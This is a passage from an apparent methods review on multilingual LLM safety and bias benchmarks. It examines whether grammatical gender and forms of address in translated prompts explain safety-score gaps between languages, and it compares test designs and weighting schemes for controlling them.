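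Another LinguaSafe rule lets translators make an item more harmful than the English original, but never less. This keeps translation from weakening the test, but the translated items may be somewhat harsher on average. A gap between English and another language could therefore partly reflect a harder or more obvious test.

*Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) is a safety test in Kazakh and Russian. A native speaker of Chinese translated questions from a Chinese safety test into English, and eight Kazakh and Russian speakers then translated them by hand into Kazakh and Russian, replacing foreign names and events with local ones. The translators aimed for natural, grammatical questions, but their published guidelines include nothing about the user's gender or the form of address.

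None of the four tests is described as keeping both masculine and feminine versions of the same item, or both familiar and formal ones. The table gives one of the main language differences from each test.

| Test | Languages | Source of the prompts | Rules on gender or address | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint institute test | 10 | Translated from English by people and machines | None | All languages within about 10 to 15 points of English; French within about 1 |
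| RefusEU | 12 | Written by models in each language | None | Llama 3.1 8B: 34.6% harmful replies in Latvian, under 1% in English |
| LinguaSafe | 12 | Native, translated and adapted | Keep the gender of names and of bias targets; check register | GPT-4o: risk score of 30.5 in Hungarian, 15.6 in English |
| Qorǵau | 2 | Translated by hand from Chinese through English, plus new local questions | None | GPT-4o: 27 unsafe replies in Russian, 8 in Kazakh, on 500 matched questions |

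### Kazakh without gender, Russian with it

Qorǵau looks like a natural experiment on gender marking. Kazakh has no grammatical gender and Russian marks it extensively, so a translator of the same English question has to add more gender information in Russian.

One sample question is about a very thin friend who hardly eats. The English version calls the friend "he". The Russian version keeps the gender with a masculine noun, adjective and pronoun, but the Kazakh version loses it because its noun and pronoun fit a man or a woman. The Russian asks "what do you think?" with the familiar *ty*, while the Kazakh uses the polite *siz*. Other Russian samples use the formal *vy*, so the form of address also varies among the Russian questions.

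Models don't consistently give more unsafe replies in the language that marks gender. Goloburda and colleagues compared four models on 500 pairs of Kazakh and Russian questions with the same meaning. GPT-4o gave 8 unsafe replies in Kazakh and 27 in Russian, and Claude gave 9 and 22. Llama-3.1-70B gave more in Kazakh, with 50 compared to 34 in Russian, as did YandexGPT, with 65 compared to 42. If Russian gender marking generally made models less safe, all four should have done worse in Russian. Each model might react to the marking differently, but then there would be no single effect to correct for.

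The full dataset allows a larger comparison, but the two languages' question sets are not identical. Both have the same 2,724 general questions, on subjects such as privacy and illegal activities, and the same 1,062 questions about Kazakhstan. The Russian set has another 597 about Russia. The percentages of unsafe replies below are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | All questions, Kazakh | All questions, Russian | General questions, Kazakh | General questions, Russian |
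|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 12.4 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Claude | 3.5 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.0 | 14.5 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| YandexGPT | 9.3 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 7.3 |

Three of the four models look less safe in Russian when all questions are counted, but three of the four look less safe in Kazakh on the general questions alone. GPT-4o's gap between the languages shrinks from about 8 points to 1.2, and the gaps for Claude and Llama change direction. The choice of questions therefore probably affects these results more than verb endings do.

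### Less safety training, or worse translation

The most common explanation for language gaps is that developers do most of their safety training in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this directly in RefusEU by training versions of Llama 3.1 that had lost most of their tendency to refuse. They used pairs of replies to harmful questions, each with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid. They trained some models on these pairs only in English and others on pairs in all 12 languages.

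The table shows the average percentage of harmful replies from the 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training | English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese | Six smaller languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| All 12 languages | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Every row uses the same test questions, so gender and form of address are also the same. Only the training changed, and this nearly closed the gap. That is better evidence than any comparison of finished models, but training on all languages also used 12 times as many examples, so part of the improvement may come from the amount of data.

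After English-only training, the 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies 3.3% of the time in the smaller languages, compared with 6.0% after training in all 12 languages. But only about half of its replies after English-only training were in the language of the question, and a refusal in another language serves a user who asks in Slovak poorly, even though it protects them.

Poor translation is another possible cause, and a single word can matter. In the joint exercise, an English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used the more neutral *menyalin* ("copy"), which affected the response. Such errors may be common. Ning and colleagues sampled a language model's translations and found errors in 71% of the Bengali ones and 36% of the Malay ones. After automatic refinement, the rates fell to 12% and 3%.

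RefusEU has large gaps between languages even though its questions weren't translated, so translation can't be the only cause. The model-written questions may be clumsier in Latvian than in English, but the reviewer judged at least 98 of 100 dangerous in every language. The gap also depends heavily on the model. In Latvian, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 34.6% of the questions, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did so for 1.6%.

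A model's weak language skills can push its safety score in either direction. Some Telugu replies in the joint exercise counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question. In Kazakh, models refused less often than in Russian and tended to offer general information. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that the models may not have recognised the risk or known enough to give a harmful answer. A model that knows the language better could then look less safe because it understands what the user wants.

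### Local law and overlooked refusals

What counts as harmful also depends on where the user lives. One item in the joint exercise was supposed to be an improper request concerning T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotator judged replies from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016, so the request was legal.

In Qorǵau, questions about Kazakhstan or Russia account for 464 of GPT-4o's 544 unsafe Russian replies. Under the criteria for these questions, the judge must assume support for Kazakhstan's official position and say whether the reply contradicts it. A reply can therefore count as unsafe because it criticises a government. Such a reply may be a risk for a company operating in Kazakhstan, but it is different from helping someone commit fraud.

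The model that judges the replies can also be wrong. In Qorǵau, GPT-4o judged all the replies, including its own, and its labels disagreed with human annotators on about 9% of a sample in each language. The largest difference between Kazakh and Russian on the matched questions is 4.6 points. Judging errors could create a difference of that size if they were more common in one language than the other.

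Politeness in the reply, as well as in the prompt, can affect measured refusal rates. Vij and colleagues report that models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, and attribute this to cultural norms. The Farsi team found that the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the reply. A polite model that explains itself before declining would therefore get a lower refusal rate than a blunt one, even if both helped with the same number of harmful requests.

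In the Japanese results, human annotators counted 152 refusals by one model on 400 prompts (38% of prompts), but the judge found only 67 of them (17% of prompts). The judge also accepted 40 replies that the annotators considered unacceptable. The annotators could see the judge's labels, which may have biased their answers toward the judge's. The published counts don't show how many of the missed refusals were indirect, so politeness may explain only some of them.

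The joint exercise used the human label wherever the two disagreed, which limits the effect on its main figures. Human labels also have problems. In one case the English and French replies were similar, but only the French annotator considered the details usable by a criminal.

LinguaSafe detects refusals with a combination of keywords and a small language model. Keywords can miss refusals in languages with several speech levels. In Korean, "I can't do that" can be the formal *hal su eopseumnida* or the less formal *hal su eopseoyo*, and a list containing only the first would miss the second. Ning and colleagues don't print their list, and the language model might catch such cases, so this error is only a possibility.

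### How much gender and address could explain

If gender marking caused much of the gap between English and other languages, languages that mark gender should generally score worse than those that don't. In a rough check using LinguaSafe, they score slightly better than the other non-English languages. The benchmark's overall risk score, where lower is safer, combines unsafe replies with a multiple-choice task in which the model picks out unsafe prompts. Averaged over the nine models that Ning and colleagues tested, the score is 24.9 for English. It is 28.3 for Arabic, Czech, Russian and Serbian, where verbs often show the gender of the speaker or addressee, and 29.3 for the other seven languages.

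So the gap is about as large without gender marking as with it. The comparison is crude because the items differ between languages and the score includes a task in which the model only classifies other people's requests. "Other" languages also aren't completely neutral. In Thai, for example, men often end a polite sentence with *khrap* and women with *kha*. Even so, GPT-4o scored 16.2 in Czech and 16.5 in Russian, close to its 15.6 in English, but 30.5 in Hungarian, which has no grammatical gender.

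RefusEU supports the same conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to less than 4% of the questions in each of Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, which all mark the speaker's gender on many adjectives and have a formal "you". Latvian also has both features, so they can't by themselves explain why its rate of harmful replies is so much higher.

Form of address is harder to rule out, because most of the languages in these tests mark formality in some way. The best counterexample is Swahili, which has neither masculine and feminine genders nor a polite "you". In the joint exercise, at least one model gave acceptable replies in Swahili to only about half the prompts that tried to override its instructions. The only other languages where this happened were Japanese and Korean, which have elaborate systems of address. A large gap can therefore arise without a choice of gender or form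 of address, though address may still have had an effect in Japanese or Korean.

Grammatical gender and formal address could more plausibly explain small gaps between languages than large ones. If the translator's choices changed a safety score by a hypothetical 2 points, that change would be about one seventeenth of the 34-point gap between Latvian and English. But it would be twice the average French gap in the joint exercise, and more than GPT-4o's 1.2-point gap on Qorǵau's general questions. A small average can also hide larger differences. In French, both models did 6 to 8 points better than in English on questions about private information, and 8 to 10 points worse on attempts to override their instructions.

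Less safety training is therefore the best-supported explanation for the largest gaps, at least in the models tested, from about 2024 and 2025. Differences in content and judging can explain many of the smaller gaps, and gender and address might explain some too. But none of the four teams reports sending a model two grammatical versions of the same request, so the 2 points could just as well be zero. The effect is still worth measuring.

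## Test designs that separate translation choices from model bias

To measure how much grammatical forms affect a score, a team has to control them, which it can do in four main ways. The run counts in the table are based on eight Italian variants per item, as for "I'm tired. Are you sure?"

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open | Italian runs for 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one variant and report it | How the model treats one kind of user | Whether a gap to English comes from the language or the variant | 1,000 |
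| Reword until nothing is marked | A score without gender marking or a form of address | Whether the new wording still tests the same thing | 1,000, plus the translators' time |
| Run every variant | The effect of each form and each combination | Other differences between the translation and the original | 8,000 |
| Assign variants at random and record them | The average effect of each form | Small effects, and effects on single items | 1,000 |

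### One model, four Italian scores

An invented example with four variants shows how the designs differ. The prompts reveal the user's gender and the form of address, but not the assistant's gender. The test has 1,000 ambiguous questions and uses BBQ's bias score. The model scores 0.12 in English.

| Italian variant | Bias score | Gap to English |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine, familiar | 0.10 | −0.02 |
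| Feminine, familiar | 0.18 | +0.06 |
| Masculine, formal | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Feminine, formal | 0.20 | +0.08 |

The gap averages +0.03. Feminine forms raise the score by 0.08 in both familiar address (from 0.10 to 0.18) and formal address (from 0.12 to 0.20). Formal address adds 0.02 for either gender.

A team that used only the masculine familiar variant would find the model slightly less biased in Italian than in English. If the team names the variant, readers know that the −0.02 applies to a man who says *tu*. Using the same forms throughout also keeps gender from varying with the content of the items. This is enough for some purposes, such as checking whether a company's new model is less biased in Italian than its old one. The company can give both models the same prompts, and the variant matters only if the two models respond to it differently.

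### The case against rewording, and a reply

Rewording removes the need to choose a variant, and EsBBQ uses it as its first option, but it can change what the test measures. The German question about the secretary, for example, lost the job title that carries the stereotype. Invented spellings have a similar problem. On one measure in the Italian degree-advice experiment, students who used an asterisk or schwa got advice much like that given to women.

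*The Lou Dataset* (Waldis, Birrer and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on seven classification tasks, such as detecting toxicity, using German texts and gender-fair rewrites of them. The rewrites changed some of the models' labels and made the models less certain. Automatic rewording is unreliable. A manual check in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) found that only 40% of a model's attempts to rewrite Italian with conventional neutral wording were fully neutral, and 38% were still fully gendered.

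A team can check whether rewording a question changed its meaning by running the reworded version in English too. If "Who assisted the executive board?" gets the same English score as "Who is the secretary?", the rewording probably hasn't weakened the stereotype. If the scores differ, the reworded English is the fairer baseline for the German version. This check requires one extra English run per reworded item, and it makes rewording a reasonable choice for tests like BBQ, where the question must not reveal the answer.

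Even a neutral prompt doesn't produce the average of the marked ones, however. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare countries, for example on which has "better vibes", either as a bare question or as part of a task such as writing a Reddit post or a news article. With the bare question, all five models leaned more towards countries of the Global North than they did on average across the settings. Similarly, a reworded version of the invented test might score 0.12 or 0.17, and we couldn't tell which from the four marked scores.

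### Running every variant

Testing eight variants of 1,000 items takes 8,000 runs. *Pushback in a Haystack* used this design for gender alone. Its main results average over the masculine and feminine versions of its Hindi and German prompts, and an appendix reports the two separately. The study used only 179 of the 1,756 test items available in each language, to keep the cost of testing many models, prompts and languages manageable.

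A single run per prompt may not be enough. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* reports that the original BBQ study and its adaptations generated one answer per prompt. It found that bias scores varied considerably between runs with different random seeds. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who take one answer per prompt can mistake this random variation for an effect of the wording. Running each prompt five times would increase the total from 8,000 runs to 40,000.

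A team can halve the number of runs by testing only four of the eight variants. These are enough to estimate the main effects if each form appears in two of them and each pairing, such as a female user with formal address, appears in one. However, the team then can't distinguish the effect of one form from a joint effect of the other two. *TCARD* (2026) uses a similar idea on a larger scale, testing 21 of 455 possible combinations of prompt instructions.

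### Random assignment and the regression

Random assignment gives each question one variant by chance, so in the example each of the four variants goes to about 250 questions. The questions with feminine forms then don't differ systematically in content from those with masculine forms, so the team can compare their average scores directly.

Social scientists use the same logic in conjoint experiments, where people choose between options, such as political candidates, whose features vary at random. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains, the average effect of a feature is then the difference between two observed means. *The Cost of a Vowel* describes a study that randomised an Italian gender form. The study showed 227 people profiles of lawyers and randomly assigned each person to see all the female lawyers described as either *avvocato*, the more common masculine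 title, or *avvocata*. The feminine title lowered the female lawyers' ratings.

A regression estimates all the effects at once:

score = item + b × Italian + c × gender + d × address + error.

"Score" is 1 for a stereotyped answer, −1 for a counter-stereotyped answer and 0 for "unknown". "Item" is a separate constant for each question, included because some questions draw more stereotyped answers than others in any language. "Italian" is 1 for an Italian run and 0 for an English one. "Gender" is ½ for feminine and −½ for masculine, "address" is ½ for formal and −½ for familiar, and both are 0 in English. Apart from chance error, the regression gives the same results as the table of four scores: b = 0.03, c = 0.08 and d = 0.02. For the feminine formal variant, adding these effects to the English average gives 0.12 + 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.20, which matches the table.

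The meaning of b depends on how the team codes the variables. If masculine and familiar are coded as 0 and feminine and formal as 1, b becomes −0.02, which is the gap for a man who says *tu*. Zhao and Ding (2021) prove a related result for the effects of the factors themselves in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*. When a regression includes interactions, shifting the codes changes how much weight each combination gets. A team can therefore choose a weighting without realising it. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a refusal, *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) uses logistic regression instead.

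Random assignment requires fewer runs but gives a less precise estimate. Suppose 30% of the Italian answers are stereotyped and 15% are counter-stereotyped. With 500 feminine and 500 masculine questions, the estimated gender effect has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 0.04. An effect of 0.08 would be hard to distinguish from chance, and an effect of 0.02 would be too small to detect.

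Running all eight variants of each question allows comparisons within the same question. If half the variation in answers comes from differences between questions, this lowers the standard error to about 0.01. Random assignment would need about 16,000 questions to match that, which means twice as many Italian runs as the full design. Random assignment therefore suits teams with plenty of questions, while running every variant is better for a small, carefully translated test.

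### Should the effect count as bias?

Averaging over variants makes sense only if they are versions of the same test item. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies generalizability theory, which is used to assess how far a score holds under other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. The paper argues that the choice of acceptable prompts is substantive rather than technical, because a paraphrase that changes what the prompt measures is a different instrument. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a similar condition for treating differences between prompts as error that averaging reduces. Researchers can disagree about whether *stanco* and *stanca* meet that condition.

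On one view, gender and address are nuisances to average out. The English item doesn't mention the user's gender, so the choice of ending is an accident of translation, much like a choice between two synonyms. The effect may also not be specific to Italian. The model might give women more stereotyped answers in English too, whenever it can tell that they are women. The English test can't detect this because it never reveals the user's gender. Anyone comparing feminine Italian with unmarked English would then mistake a bias that the model has in both languages for one caused by Italian.

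The opposing view is that people who write in Italian or Hebrew can't avoid these forms for long, so the effect is part of how the model treats them. In the example, the score averages 0.19 for women and 0.11 for men. The overall average of 0.15 hides the finding that women get more stereotyped answers. *It's How You Ask* makes a similar point about English, noting that most bias studies examine how models depict people and few test whether models work equally well for different users. On this view, the test should report a difference between *stanco* and *stanca* as a result.

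The choice between these views depends on what the score is for. To compare languages, a team should hold the user as constant as possible by averaging over the variants with equal weights. It could also add English prompts that state the user's gender, although "I'm a woman" draws far more attention to gender than a final vowel does. To predict harm to users, the team should weight the variants by how often people write them and report the scores for women and men separately.

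### Weighting by real users

In the example, the weighted score is

0.10 + 0.08 × (share of feminine prompts) + 0.02 × (share of formal prompts).

Suppose that 40% of the prompts to a homework app are feminine and 10% are formal. The score is then 0.134, which is 0.014 above the English score. If 70% of the prompts to a health insurer's assistant are feminine and 80% are formal, the score is 0.172, or 0.052 above the English score. The gap is almost four times as large for the same model. Real weights would also have to include the many messages that show neither gender nor formality.

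The weights change the average score here but not the gender effect, which is 0.08 in both familiar and formal address. They would also change the gender effect if gender and address interacted. For example, if the feminine formal variant scored 0.28 instead of 0.20, the gender effect would be 0.08 in familiar address and 0.16 in formal address. The average effect would then be 0.12 with equal weights, but 0.088 if 10% of prompts were formal.

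This kind of reweighting has changed a published result in political science. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai reanalysed an experiment in which Americans chose between hypothetical candidates. With all combinations of features equally likely, being a woman had almost no effect in congressional races (−0.09 percentage points). When they weighted the combinations to match the actual members of Congress in each party, being a woman was a disadvantage for Republicans and an advantage for Democrats. Equal weighting had hidden these effects by including many unrealistic candidates.

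### Persona prompts compared with the language itself

Another approach is to state the persona and keep the prompt in English. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) tested whether this gives the same results as prompting in the other language. The study put 600 questions from an English advice forum, on subjects such as a father-in-law who enters the house unannounced, to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the persona condition, the model was told that it was a native speaker of a language such as Korean, but it read and answered the question in English. In the native-language condition, it read a translated question and answered in that language, and the answer was translated into English for analysis.

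In a separate task, the models had to choose one of three kinds of action. The table shows the percentages, and its last two columns are averages over 12 languages.

| Recommended action | Plain English | Native-speaker persona | Native language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront the person | 34.1 | 32.3 | 28.8 |
| Take a less direct route, such as mediation | 52.0 | 53.4 | 57.6 |
| Withdraw or wait | 13.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |

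Telling a model to act as a Korean speaker is a poor substitute for testing it in Korean. Changing the language lowered the rate of confrontation by 5.3 points, while the persona lowered it by only 1.8. The persona's written advice also had a more positive tone but was less concrete and gave less help with planning.

The comparison separates a stated persona from the language, but not the persona that the grammar implies. Won and Hu's instruction to answer is formal in German (*Beantworten Sie*), familiar in Italian (*Rispondi*) and masculine in Arabic, so a difference between German and Italian answers could partly reflect the form of address.

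The translated questions vary as well. For each one, a program produced 32 candidates and kept one whose translations back into English were both stable and close to the original. For "How can I ask my parents to respect my privacy?", it chose a Korean sentence in a plain written style over one with a polite *-yo* ending. Their similarity scores were almost the same, 0.978 and 0.974, but the plain sentence's back-translations never varied, so a tiny difference in the English decided the Korean speech level.

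Won and Hu repeated the analysis with only the closest translations, and the difference in confrontation between the two conditions kept its direction in all 12 languages. But closeness in English can't rule out an effect of gender or address, since English doesn't mark them. Researchers could measure how much of the 5.3 points comes from the implied persona by running the native-language condition with masculine and feminine prompts, and with both forms of address.

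### What to report about a translation

Readers can interpret a gap between languages only if they know which forms the prompts used. The table lists what a test report should state, with entries for the invented Italian test.

| What to state | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Who or what translated the test, and who checked it | Machine translation, corrected by two native speakers |
| Gender of the user | Masculine or feminine, assigned at random to each item |
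| Gender of the assistant | Not shown in any item |
| Form of address, in the items and in the instructions around them | *Tu* or *Lei*, assigned at random; instructions match the item |
| Reworded items | 40 of 1,000, each also run in reworded English |
| Score for each variant | 0.10, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.20 |
| Weights behind the overall score | Equal |
| Runs per prompt, and temperature | Five runs at temperature 1 |

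Some teams already publish part of this. Where necessary, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues label their Spanish and Catalan templates with the gender each applies to, and they release the templates and code. The FilBBQ team published its translation notes.

A general quality score can't replace a record of each item's gender and form of address. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) uses automatic scores and a language model to look for errors in five English benchmarks that DeepL translated into 20 European languages. Such checks can find mistranslations, but *stanco* and *stanca*, the masculine and feminine forms of "tired" in Italian, are both correct, so neither would count as an error. The most useful record is a label on each item, because another team can then recompute the score with weights that fit its own users.
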